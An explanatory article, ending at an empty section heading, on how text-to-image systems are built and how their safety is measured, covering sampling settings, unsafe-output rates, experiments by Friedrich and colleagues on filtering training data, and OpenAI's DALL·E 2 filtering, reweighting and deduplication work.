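# Evaluating text-to-image models: what a reader must know to judge claims about their safety and behaviour

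## How a text-to-image system is built and where its safety can come from

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Midjourney, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini also have image generators. Most people use them for posters, illustrations and jokes, but some try to make pornography, gore or fake photographs of real people. Researchers and developers measure how often a model produces such pictures, and the public usually sees only a single percentage.

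To interpret that percentage, a reader must know whether it describes a model or a system. The *model* is the trained network that produces the image. The *system* is the model plus everything else a user's request passes through, such as a chat assistant that may decline it, a language model that rewrites it, and classifiers that block the request or the finished image. A company can run a model inside a strict system while a hobbyist runs the same model without any of these additions.

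### Training on captioned pictures

Training begins with a large collection of images, each with a caption. It adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the network can produce the kind of image that goes with a given caption. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained a fairly small model from scratch, which gives an idea of the scale. Their full collection had 7.94 million image-caption pairs, the generator had 1.2 billion parameters, and training ran for 100,000 steps of 256 images each, or about three passes over the collection. Nearly all their training images came from other image models. Commercial developers draw on wider sources. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, the company lists public internet material, data from partners, and data from users and its own trainers. (A system card is a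 developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards.)

Developers can make a model safer at this stage by running a classifier over the collection and removing whatever it flags. OpenAI does this, and Google DeepMind describes "extensive filtering and data labeling" for Nano Banana 2, an image model in the Gemini family. Neither company reports what share of images it removed. Even with a perfect classifier, a model could still produce unsafe images by combining things it learned from harmless ones. For example, a model that can draw knives, people and red liquid has most of what it needs to draw a stabbing. Friedrich and colleagues suspect this is why their models still produced some unsafe images after they had removed every flagged image from the training data.

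The image generator cannot work on words directly, so a second component, the text encoder, turns the prompt into arrays of numbers that steer it. Developers often take an encoder that somebody else trained and freeze it, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the generator learns. Friedrich and colleagues used a frozen encoder called T5-Gemma, then retrained with two others, CLIP and SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to drop unsafe meanings, lowered the rate of unsafe pictures. Developers have to choose the encoder early, because the generator learns to respond to one encoder's numbers and swapping it later is hard.

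### From noise to a picture

Most open models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for flow-matching models, which include FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. These models work on a latent, a smaller array of numbers, instead of on pixels. A separate network compresses each picture into a latent and, at the end, expands the finished latent back into pixels.

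During training, the procedure takes the latent of a real image, x₀, and an array of pure noise of the same size, x₁, and blends them:

z = (1 − σ) x₀ + σ x₁

Here σ is the noise level, which runs from 0, where the blend z is the clean image, to 1, where it is all noise. The network receives z, σ and the encoded caption, and is trained to output x₁ − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. Ziv and Sharif call this output the velocity.

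Generation runs the other way, with no real image underneath. The sampler, the program that drives the network, starts from pure noise, asks the network for the velocity v, and moves the latent a short distance against it. For a step from noise level σ down to a lower level σ′, the simplest version is:

z_new = z − (σ − σ′) v

It then repeats this from the new position until σ reaches zero. The encoded prompt goes into every prediction, which is how the words shape the picture. Older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 typically predict the noise itself, and they tend to follow a more curved path and need more steps. The difference hardly matters for reading a safety result, since both types have the same user settings.

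### Seed, steps and guidance

Three settings change the output while the model stays exactly the same.

The *seed* is a number that fixes the starting noise. Changing it gives a different picture for the same prompt, and one picture may be safe and the other unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues took 256 prompts from their test set, which consists mostly of adversarial prompts (those written to draw out a forbidden image), and generated 16 images for each with the model they had trained on filtered data. For 57% of the prompts, none of the images was unsafe, and for 2%, all of them were. The other 40% gave unsafe images on only some seeds. A test that generates one image per prompt will therefore pass many prompts that could fail with another seed.

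The *number of steps* is how many stages the sampler takes to turn noise into an image. Using fewer steps is faster, but Ziv and Sharif found that it also tends to make the images less safe. They ran 1,000 sexually explicit prompts through FLUX Dev at its usual 50 steps and again at 16, and the share of images flagged by NudeNet, a nudity detector, rose from 25.6% to 28.1%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, going from 28 steps to 16 raised the share from 24.3% to 24.9%, which is too small a change to rely on. The larger increase comes with few-step models, which developers train to imitate a slower "teacher" model in one to four steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the fast edition of Large, reached 32.3% on the same prompts. Because Turbo has different parameters, it counts as a different model and needs its own safety test.

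The *guidance scale* sets how hard the prompt pulls. At each step the sampler obtains two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

v_guided = v_empty + ω (v_prompt − v_empty)

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary prediction, and larger values of ω make the picture follow the words more closely. The picture would probably depict a risky prompt more literally at a higher scale, but only a test that varies nothing but the scale could show this. Some models, including FLUX Dev, take the scale as an input and need only one prediction per step.

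Published tests use different values for these settings. The benchmark *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) ran FLUX Dev at 28 steps and guidance 7.0, whereas Ziv and Sharif ran it at 50 steps and guidance 3.5. Within the benchmark, the step count ranges from 20 for one model to 50 for others, and guidance ranges from 4.5 to 7.0. Varying the settings by model can be fair, because each model has settings at which it works well. But because settings also differ between papers, two papers can report different rates for "FLUX Dev" without either having made a mistake.

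### Generation inside a chat model

In March 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default image generator from DALL·E, a separate diffusion model, to one built into GPT-4o, the chat model itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) adds that the company trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text, so that it learned how images relate to words and to one another.

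Beyond that, OpenAI has published little about the design. *Image generator from GPT-4o*, an article by the German technology outlet heise online, offers hypotheses and labels them as such. The most specific hint is in the prompt for one of OpenAI's demonstration pictures, which shows a woman writing on a whiteboard. The prompt, which appears in OpenAI's *Vi presenterar bildgenerering med 4o* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch post, has her draw a chain from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels. If GPT-4o literally works this way, it is partly a diffusion model after all, but a demo prompt is weak evidence.

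The same picture is labelled "Best of 8", and others "Best of ~16", presumably because someone at OpenAI picked the best of that many attempts. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but a poor guide to what it usually does.

Building the generator into a chat model changes where safety can come from. Such a design may have no separate text encoder to swap for a safer one. The whole conversation, including any photos the user uploaded, can influence the picture. The settings also differ. For Janus-Pro-7B, an open model of this kind, *T2I-RiskyPrompt* lists a temperature instead of a step count. The temperature controls how randomly the model picks each piece of the image.

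### One prompt through a hosted product

Suppose a parent types "a poster for the school play, with a big pirate battle" into ChatGPT, an ordinary request with some violence in it. The account below follows OpenAI's descriptions, which are more detailed than those for the other hosted products considered here. Google DeepMind's product page for Nano Banana 2 lists dataset filtering, adversarial testing and an invisible watermark, but doesn't describe how a single request is handled.

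Before a request reaches the image model, OpenAI uses a language model to check it against policy and can refuse it. In the 2025 version, the chat model itself did this. A parent's request for a poster of a pirate battle should pass these checks. Blocking it would be over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the policy allows.

*Rewriting.* The chat model then changes the request. OpenAI writes in its developer documentation, *Image generation*, that the chat model "will automatically revise your prompt" for better results. The revision might specify cartoon pirates with wooden swords or cannon fire and wounded sailors, and either would be a fair expansion of the parent's words. It can also specify who appears in the picture when the user has left that open, and Google's Gemini drew heavy criticism on this subject in 2024. Microsoft warns developers who use DALL·E 3 on its Azure cloud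 that they cannot switch rewriting off, and that the same prompt may be rewritten differently each time. Anyone who tests such a product with a fixed list of prompts is therefore testing the language model's revisions of those prompts. OpenAI and Microsoft both return the revised text to developers, and a careful tester would keep it.

Newer products add a planning stage, in which the system reasons about the request before drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) calls this thinking mode. It can search the web, use tools and make several images from one prompt. Google's Gemini 3 image models have a similar stage that produces interim images before the final one, according to CometAPI, a weak source because it resells access to AI models. Thinking mode was safer in OpenAI's own test, although planning could make an image less safe by bringing in web material that the user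 never wrote. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 22.0% of the pictures broke OpenAI's policy in ordinary mode and 6.7% did in thinking mode, before any filtering. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn bad requests into acceptable ones. OpenAI used its own prompts and automatic grader, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

*Input filter.* According to OpenAI, a separate safety model, which it calls a monitor, checks all the text and images sent to the image generation tool and can stop the process there. The text may have been rewritten by then, so it can differ from what the user typed. A gory rewrite of the poster request could get it blocked even if the request was harmless, and a toned-down rewrite could let it through.

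*Generation.* The image model now runs, and its output depends on how it was made, including its training data, and on the random starting noise. On most tries the pirates would look fine for a school corridor, but on some there might be a lot of blood.

The *output filter* examines the finished image before the user gets it. It is the only check on the picture itself, so it is the one that can catch a bad result from an innocent prompt. It can miss bad images, and how often it does depends on the kind of image.

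If the system returns the poster, it carries standard provenance metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that OpenAI now also uses. These marks help people later identify the picture as AI-generated, but they do not affect what it shows.

According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, developers can reach the same model either by calling it directly or by going through a chat model that uses it as a tool. For an earlier model, gpt-image-1, OpenAI also let developers set the filtering to standard or "less restrictive". A result for gpt-image-1 therefore means little unless the tester states which setting was on.

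### A photo as a second input

Many products now also accept pictures. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* explains that Nano Banana users can supply text, images or both, and then keep editing in conversation. Uploaded photos can show real people, which makes filtering harder. "Show this man in handcuffs outside a courthouse" is an acceptable prompt for a crime novel's cover if the man is fictional. With a photo of a neighbour attached, the same prompt is a request for a fake news picture. A filter that checks the prompt and the photo separately could pass both, because each is unobjectionable on its own. OpenAI's September 2026 card lists joint analysis of uploaded images and prompts to address this problem.

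A system can also apply stricter rules to edits than to new pictures. When GPT-4o's generator launched, OpenAI allowed photorealistic pictures of children from text alone but did not allow edits to uploaded photos of children. It enforced this with a classifier that sorted each upload into one of three groups (no realistic person, adult, child), tuned to label doubtful cases as "child". As a result, some young-looking adults could not edit their own photos, which OpenAI knew and accepted. Many public benchmarks use only text prompts, so they do not test these restrictions on edits.

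### The same prompt on a downloaded model

An open-weight model, such as FLUX Dev or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the parent has a suitable graphics card and runs FLUX Dev at home, the prompt goes into the text encoder exactly as typed, the sampler removes noise for 50 steps, the decoder turns the latent into pixels, and the program saves the file to disk. Nothing refuses or rewrites the request, and nothing checks the picture. The parent can change the seed, the steps and the guidance, and can generate two hundred posters and keep one.

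Developers can ship a filter along with the weights. Early releases of Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that compares each picture with a fixed list of unsafe concepts. But such a filter runs on the user's own machine, and Friedrich and colleagues point out that users can remove such defences. The protection that remains is whatever the developer built into the parameters through the training data, the choice of encoder, or later training.

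Concept erasure is an attempt to add safety at that last point. The developer briefly retrains the finished model so that its prediction for a concept, such as "nudity", moves away from that concept. When Ziv and Sharif applied ESD, a common erasure method, to FLUX Dev, the share of images that NudeNet flagged fell from 25.6% to 5.7%. ESD worked less well on fast models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, where the share fell from 32.3% to 15.0%. Their own method, designed for few-step models, reduced the share to 4.6% on the fast FLUX Schnell, while the earlier methods they tried left at least 16.1%. The advantage of erasure is that the downloaded model includes it. But anyone who has the parameters can train them further, and Friedrich and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output again.

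### The unsafe output rate

The percentage that most safety claims rest on is the unsafe output rate. Friedrich and colleagues define it as a probability:

q = Pr[G(y) = 1]

Suppose a tester draws a prompt at random from a stated set, and the model generates an image y from it. A judge G, either a person or a classifier, returns 1 if y is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The probability that G returns 1 is q. In practice, the tester estimates q by generating thousands of images and reporting the share that G flagged.

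The definition carries over to a whole system if y is what the user finally gets and a blocked request counts as no unsafe image. But this counts blocks the same as safe images, so a system that blocked every request would score zero, the best possible result. OpenAI's September 2026 card avoids this problem by separately reporting the shares of prompts that ended in a safe image, in a block, or in an unsafe image that the user would have seen.

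q is meaningful only when the prompts, filters and judge are specified. The table shows how much q varies when one thing other than the model changes.

| What changes | Model | One way | The other way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge (Ziv and Sharif) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 24.3% with NudeNet | 54.2% with the Stable Diffusion checker |
| Unit of counting (Ziv and Sharif) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, NudeNet | 24.3% of images | 52.4% of prompts, any of five images |
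| Prompts (Friedrich and colleagues) | Their model trained on unfiltered data | 0.9% on safe prompts | 22.8% on adversarial prompts |
| Filters (OpenAI, April 2026) | ChatGPT Images 2.0, ordinary mode | 22.0% before filters | 0.9% after filters |

The two judges in the first row scored the same images. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, while the other measures how close an image is to a list of unsafe concepts. Ziv and Sharif regard the two as consistent, and both judges do generally put the same model ahead. But the failure rates they give for a model differ by more than a factor of two.

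The second row concerns how unsafe images are counted. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines two rates: the share of all images that the judge flags, and the share of prompts for which it flags at least one of K images. The second rate can only grow as K grows. If each image in Ziv and Sharif's test had independently carried the same 24.3% risk of being unsafe, about 75% of prompts would have produced at least one unsafe image in five. The actual figure was 52.4%, so the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, which is in line with what Friedrich and colleagues found with their 16 seeds. The per-image rate is closer to the situation of someone who asks once, and the per-prompt rate to that of someone who keeps trying until a forbidden image appears.

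The mix of prompts matters just as much. Friedrich and colleagues report an overall rate of 20.6% for their model trained on unfiltered data, using a test set of 9,000 adversarial prompts and 1,000 safe ones. If half the prompts had been safe, the rate would have been about 12%. Neither number estimates the rate for ordinary users, and the researchers say their test set does not reflect typical use.

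A low unsafe rate can also come from a model that draws badly. After 12,500 training steps, all of Friedrich and colleagues' models still produced only noise, and the judge flagged none of it as unsafe. Papers therefore usually report quality scores alongside the unsafe rate. These scores show whether a safety measure damaged the images, not whether the images are safe. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. CLIPScore uses the CLIP network to measure how well an image matches its prompt. ImageReward, a model trained on people's choices between images, predicts how much people would like a given image.

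## Experiments that change only the training data

Text-to-image models usually differ in their training images, network design, text encoder and amount of later training, and most developers keep the training images secret. A difference between two models' rates of unsafe output therefore shows little about the effect of the images. Measuring that effect requires training the same network several times and changing only the images, which is slow and expensive. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2022 while preparing DALL·E 2. Friedrich and colleagues made a much fuller attempt in May 2026, using roughly 6,300 hours of high-end graphics processor time even though their network was small.

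### Seven collections, one network

Friedrich and colleagues ran LlavaGuard, a model built to judge whether an image is safe, over their full, mostly synthetic collection. It checked for nine categories of unsafe content, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm, and flagged 96,000 images, or 1.2%. The researchers then put together seven collections that differed in size and in their share of flagged images, and trained the same network on each for the same number of steps.

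Each of the seven models generated one image for each of the 10,000 test prompts. The adversarial part of the test set has 1,000 prompts for every unsafe category. LlavaGuard judged the images, and three other judges gave different rates but a similar pattern.

| Training collection | Images | Flagged images | Flagged share | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
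| Filtered | 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| Original | 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| Original plus copies of flagged images | 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| Original plus more copies | 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| Random sample | 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| Small random sample | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 1.4% |
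| All flagged images, fewer safe ones | 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% |

In the collections of about 8 million images, the unsafe output rate rose with the share of flagged images and then flattened. Raising that share from 5% to 9.6% increased the unsafe output rate by less than one percentage point.

The researchers had only 96,000 flagged images, so they reached 5% and 9.6% by copying them, drawing equal numbers of copies from each category. Some categories were tiny. Self-harm made up 0.2% of the flagged images, about 190 pictures, so each of those must appear several hundred times in the 9.6% collection. The two enlarged collections therefore differ from the original in repetition and category mix as well as in flagged share. The million-image collection provides a check on this. It holds every flagged image once, in the original mix, and gave almost the same rate (26.2%)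 as the one full of copies (26.4%).

Friedrich and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results:

q(p) = q₀ + Δ · pⁿ / (hⁿ + pⁿ)

Here p is the flagged share of the training images, q₀ is the unsafe output rate when p is zero, and Δ is the most that flagged images can add to that rate. The curve has risen by half of Δ when p reaches h, and n sets how sharply it bends. The best fit has q₀ = 16.6%, Δ = 10.6 points and h = 1.2%, so the curve levels off at about 27%. The researchers take the value of h to mean that uncurated web data already has half of its maximum effect. The fit is weak support for that conclusion, because the seven collections contain only four different flagged shares, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can pass close to almost any four points that rise and then flatten. Their collection also isn't ordinary web data.

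### Is it the share of unsafe images or their number?

The number of unsafe images in a collection, U, is the size of the collection, N, times the unsafe share, p:

U = N × p

Filtering a collection lowers both the number (U) and the share (p) of the images it targets, so a simple before-and-after test cannot show which of them matters. This affects developers with billions of images. If the number matters, a filter that misses one image in ten thousand becomes less adequate as the collection grows, whereas if the share matters, the same filter works equally well at any size.

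Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of flagged images in the training data affected the unsafe output rate more than their number did. They first held the share at 1.2% and shrank the collection from 8 million images to 1 million. This cut the number of flagged images from 96,000 to 12,100, but the unsafe output rate only changed from 20.6% to 21.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. They then kept the original 96,000 flagged images and removed most of the safe ones, which raised the flagged share from 1.2% to 9.6%. The unsafe output rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

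Every model was trained on 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so each image was used about three times with a collection of 8 million and about 26 times with a collection of 1 million. The model trained on the smaller collection was therefore trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images about eight times as often. With a fixed amount of training, a higher share of unsafe images always means more exposure to them.

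Friedrich and colleagues also tried to separate these effects, using an extra model trained on a collection with a 0.6% flagged share. Training it for twice as long doubled its exposure to flagged images, but the unsafe output rate barely changed (18.4% to 18.8%). Doubling the share to 1.2% at the original training length added 1.6 points. This supports their view, but the test is modest. It involved a single training run, it doubled the exposure where the main comparison multiplies it by eight, and the rates come from a subset of 4,000 prompts with a margin of error of about a point either way. They limit their claim to a fixed amount of training.

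The smallest collection is an exception to the finding that only the share of unsafe images in the training data matters. When the model was trained on 100,000 images, 1.2% of them unsafe, 23.5% of the images it generated were unsafe, well above the figure for larger collections with the same share. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since each image was used about 256 times in training. The finding rests on collections of 1 million to 8 million images, and nobody has run the experiment at the size of a commercial collection.

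### How much did filtering help?

Removing the flagged images from the original collection lowered the unsafe output rate from 20.6% to 16.6%. On the adversarial prompts alone, the rate fell from 22.8% to 18.3%, a drop of 4.5 points, or about a fifth. In their discussion, Friedrich and colleagues say that filtering lowers the adversarial rate by about 10 points and removes about 35% of the risk. They measured those reductions from a collection whose flagged share they had raised to 5% by copying unsafe images.

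The paper's most quotable claim is a "17-fold amplification", from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs. These percentages aren't comparable, because the 1.2% is a share of the training images, while the 20.6% comes from a set of prompts in which nine out of ten ask for something unsafe. On safe prompts, the same model produced 0.9% unsafe images, which is less than the share in its training data. The ratio also falls below three when 9.6% of the training images are flagged, and it would be infinite for the filtered model, which produced 16.6% unsafe images after training on none. The useful number is the difference between the 1.2% model and the filtered model, about 4 percentage points.

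Training involves chance, so one model per dataset is weak evidence for a 4-point difference. Friedrich and colleagues therefore retrained the model on the filtered and the original data with four more random seeds each, and generated five sets of images from every model. The rates ranged from 20.6% to 22.9% with the original data and from 11.4% to 20.1% with the filtered data, so comparing a single pair of runs could have shown a benefit of almost nothing or of 11 points. The averages were 21.8% for the original data and 17.7% for the filtered data, and all five filtered models averaged lower than any of the unfiltered ones, so the effect is real. However, the first row and first column of the published results grid hold identical numbers, which separate runs would not produce, so they were probably copied by mistake. Leaving them out does not change the order of the models, but the exact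 spread is uncertain.

For safe prompts the models produced between 5 and 15 unsafe images per thousand, with no pattern. Friedrich and colleagues go a bit too far in concluding that unsafe training data is "invisible to benign users". When a test turns up about ten unsafe images, chance alone can easily move the count by three in either direction, so the test would miss a real rise from 1.0% to 1.3%. Over a million ordinary requests, that rise would mean 3,000 more unsafe images. The distinction between safe and "adversarial" prompts is also less sharp than it sounds. The researchers took many of their prompts from sites such as civitai.com, where people share image models, so real users typed at least some of the "adversarial" ones.

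The effect also depended on the kind of unsafe image. Pictures of weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged images, but restoring the flagged images to the filtered collection raised weapons output by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9% of the flagged images, and nudity output rose by 1.8 points, close to half of the total effect. According to Friedrich and colleagues, a network needs examples to draw something visually specific like a naked body, while hate or humiliation depends on the context of a scene, which the text encoder may supply. They therefore recommend the strictest filtering for nudity and sexual content.

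That reasoning is plausible, but the evidence that hate and self-harm respond little to training data is weak, because the counts are small enough that they could hide a real effect. The original collection held about 190 self-harm pictures, and only 18 of the 10,000 images from the model trained on it counted as self-harm. The count rose to 82 with the 5% collection, where copying had made self-harm pictures much more common, then fell to 60 at 9.6%.

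### Why a filtered model still makes unsafe images

Even with no flagged image in its training data, the model produced unsafe images for 16.6% of the prompts. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe training images, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter collection that included an image only if all four of their judges classified it as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images but lowered the unsafe output rate only to 13.6%. The filter is demanding, since most of the images it removed had been flagged only by LlamaGuard-3, which is far stricter than the other judges on these pictures. Missed images might therefore explain three percentage points of the 16.6%, but not the rest.

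Next they checked whether the remaining unsafe outputs came from using synthetic pictures. They took 1.5 million real web photographs, removed those that LlavaGuard flagged, and trained the network again on the rest. The unsafe output rate rose to 23.1%, which was higher than the 20.6% for the model trained on unfiltered synthetic pictures. The size of the collection doesn't explain this, because a model trained on a filtered synthetic collection of 769,000 images had a rate of 15.3%. But real photographs differ from generated ones in subject, style and captions, and we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

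The researchers did not train any model on the real photographs with the flagged ones left in. The 4-point benefit of filtering therefore applies to training pictures that came mostly from FLUX and Midjourney and already reflect whatever those developers did to limit explicit content. The benefit could be larger or smaller with real photographs. This is probably the biggest gap in the study, since commercial developers train at least partly on real images.

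The choice of text encoder affected the unsafe output rate more than the filtering did. The table gives the rate for each of the three encoders Friedrich and colleagues tried.

| Text encoder | Filtered data | Original data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

CLIP and SafeCLIP have the same design, so the 5-point gap between them on filtered data comes from SafeCLIP's safety training. A developer using SafeCLIP with unfiltered data would have had a lower rate than one using either of the other encoders with filtered data. Filtering the data and using SafeCLIP together reduced the rate from 20.6% to 9.6%. Images scored slightly lower on ImageReward with CLIP and SafeCLIP than with T5-Gemma. The scores for CLIP and SafeCLIP were about equal, so the safety training doesn't seem to be the cause.

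If a safer encoder helps, the ordinary one may carry a general "unsafe" signal that a developer could remove. Friedrich and colleagues looked for one by encoding 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts with T5-Gemma and subtracting one average from the other. They then removed the resulting direction from the encoded prompts at generation time. This did not reduce the unsafe output rate, which was 15.6% before and 16.8% after. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%. The result rules out only the simplest version of the idea, in which the signal is a single direction in the encoder's output.

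Making the network three times larger also made little difference (16.3% with filtered data and 19.7% with the original). Having ruled out these other explanations, Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the generator combines harmless things into unsafe ones, but no experiment in the paper shows this directly.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually train a model further after the main run, often on a small set of attractive pictures, to make its images look better. Friedrich and colleagues trained all seven models further on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 pictures that all their judges had called safe. The unsafe output rate rose for every model, including the filtered model, where it went from 16.6% to 25.3%.

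After fine-tuning, the model trained on the original collection was at 26.6%, only 1.3 points above the model trained on the filtered collection. A developer would normally be choosing between these two collections, and the filtered model's rate varied enough between training runs that the true difference could be zero. The researchers describe the benefit of filtering as "reduced but not erased", based on the gap between the filtered model and the one with a 9.6% flagged share, which narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The safer text encoder kept more of its benefit. The SafeCLIP model's rate also rose by about 9 points, but it was still 5.5 to 6 points below the T5-Gemma model's.

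The fine-tuning was extreme, with about 1,600 passes through the small picture set. When the researchers repeated it on different hardware, the SafeCLIP model's images degraded into artifacts that triggered the judge. They then cut the training to a twentieth of its length, and the T5-Gemma model's score still rose by 8.7 points, so the result doesn't depend on such long training.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on safe pictures makes a model less safe because the model learns to draw better and more realistically, which makes its unsafe images easier to recognise. If so, the unsafe rate before fine-tuning was low partly because the model drew badly. Their training records are also consistent with drawing skill affecting the rate. A quarter of the way through training, the filtered and the original models both scored about 33% unsafe with one seed, and the rates fell as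 training went on. A partly trained network makes deformed images, and a judge can easily mistake deformed bodies for injuries. The measured rate would then depend on drawing skill in more than one way, which makes comparisons between models of different quality hard to interpret.

### Have newer models become less safe?

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe output rate rose by about 6 points a year on average. The correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58, where 1 would mean that every newer model was worse than every older one, so the trend is real but has many exceptions. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply while nudity stayed flat, as one would expect if developers had filtered out nudity but not the other categories.

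This is a correlation, and the 17 models differ in almost everything. In the controlled experiments, tripling the size of the network did not raise the unsafe output rate, so size alone is an unlikely explanation, at least for small models. Training on real photographs and fine-tuning for visual appeal each raised the rate a lot, and a developer could do both without caring any less about safety. Friedrich and colleagues say that better drawing ability could produce the trend, and that a developer may target only illegal content and so score badly on a broader test. Felix Friedrich, the lead author, also works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the computing power, so the company has an interest in this reading of the trend, though the reading is still reasonable. Checking it would require the developers' training records, which few have published.

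### What filtering did to DALL·E 2

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. But the scores they used, FID, CLIPScore and ImageReward, would hardly change if filtering altered who appears in the pictures. OpenAI found in 2022 that filtering can cause such a change.

In a post about DALL·E 2, OpenAI describes building classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content. The company began with a few hundred examples per category, then asked people to label the images that were hardest for the classifiers. It set the classifiers for high recall, so they caught nearly everything unsafe but also flagged many acceptable images. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later, but removing something it has already learned is much harder. As a result, the filters removed about 5% of the training data, and most of those images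 broke no rule.

OpenAI tested the filtering by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it, but OpenAI gives no rates, so readers can't compare this benefit with the 4 points that Friedrich and colleagues measured.

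Filtering also strengthened a gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered one drew almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the original data may show women in sexualised settings more often, so a filter for sexual content removes more images of women, and that the classifiers themselves may also be biased. To check for the bias on a larger scale, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent, and the word "man" 6% less frequent.

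OpenAI fixed this by giving some images more weight in training. It gives the example of a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, two-thirds of the remaining images are cats, and a model trained on them will generate too many cats. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance.

In a real collection nobody knows in advance which groups have lost images, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, with both equally likely beforehand. The weight for an image is then:

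weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered collection and a third of the filtered one. A classifier that recognises a dog should therefore give a 60% chance that the image is from the unfiltered collection, so the dog's weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A cat's weight is 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which brings dogs back to half of the weighted collection.

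This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A perfect classifier would predict exactly which images the filter keeps, so it would give every surviving image the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could detect broad features of an image, such as "contains a dog", but not the filter's exact decisions.

After reweighting, the frequency of both words was within 1% of its original level, and the model's output for the problem prompts looked much more like that of the unfiltered model. In reporting this result, OpenAI's post swaps the two earlier figures, giving 14% for "man" and 6% for "woman". The original order is probably right, because it fits the explanation that the filter removed more images of women. The swap makes it unclear which word ended up slightly more common than before and which slightly less, but this hardly matters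 with changes so small. A bigger limitation is that caption words are only a stand-in for what the pictures show, as OpenAI acknowledges. The reweighting also corrected only the bias that the filter had added, and left the unfiltered model's preference for male CEOs in place.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women. The filters that Friedrich and colleagues used mainly removed weapons, nudity, violence and sexual content, so they could easily have introduced a similar bias, but the study did not look for one.

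### Copied training images

OpenAI's other experiment with DALL·E 2's data concerned copying. Earlier versions of the model sometimes reproduced a training image almost exactly, which can infringe copyright or expose a private photo. OpenAI gave a model 50,000 prompts taken from the model's training captions, sorted the results by how closely they resembled the original images, and checked the top matches by hand. A few hundred, less than 1%, were true copies. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the training data, such as a drawing of a clock that appeared repeatedly with the hands in different positions.

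This suggested removing the near-duplicates. Comparing every image with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. This found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a test sample, but missed pairs that were split between two clusters. Different clusterings split different pairs, so searching five of them raised the figure to 97%. Removing the duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter.

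OpenAI worried that losing so much data would hurt the model, so it trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. People slightly preferred images from the model trained on the reduced collection. That model also reproduced no training images when OpenAI repeated the test with 50,000 prompts, even when OpenAI compared each result with the entire training collection. This is a strong result for prompts of this kind, but it doesn't rule out copying in response to other prompts or when somebody tries to extract a particular image.

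The link between repetition and copying is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Friedrich and colleagues' 5% and 9.6% collections, which repeat some unsafe pictures hundreds of times. A model trained on them might reproduce those pictures instead of learning to draw unsafe content in general.

### Audits of public collections

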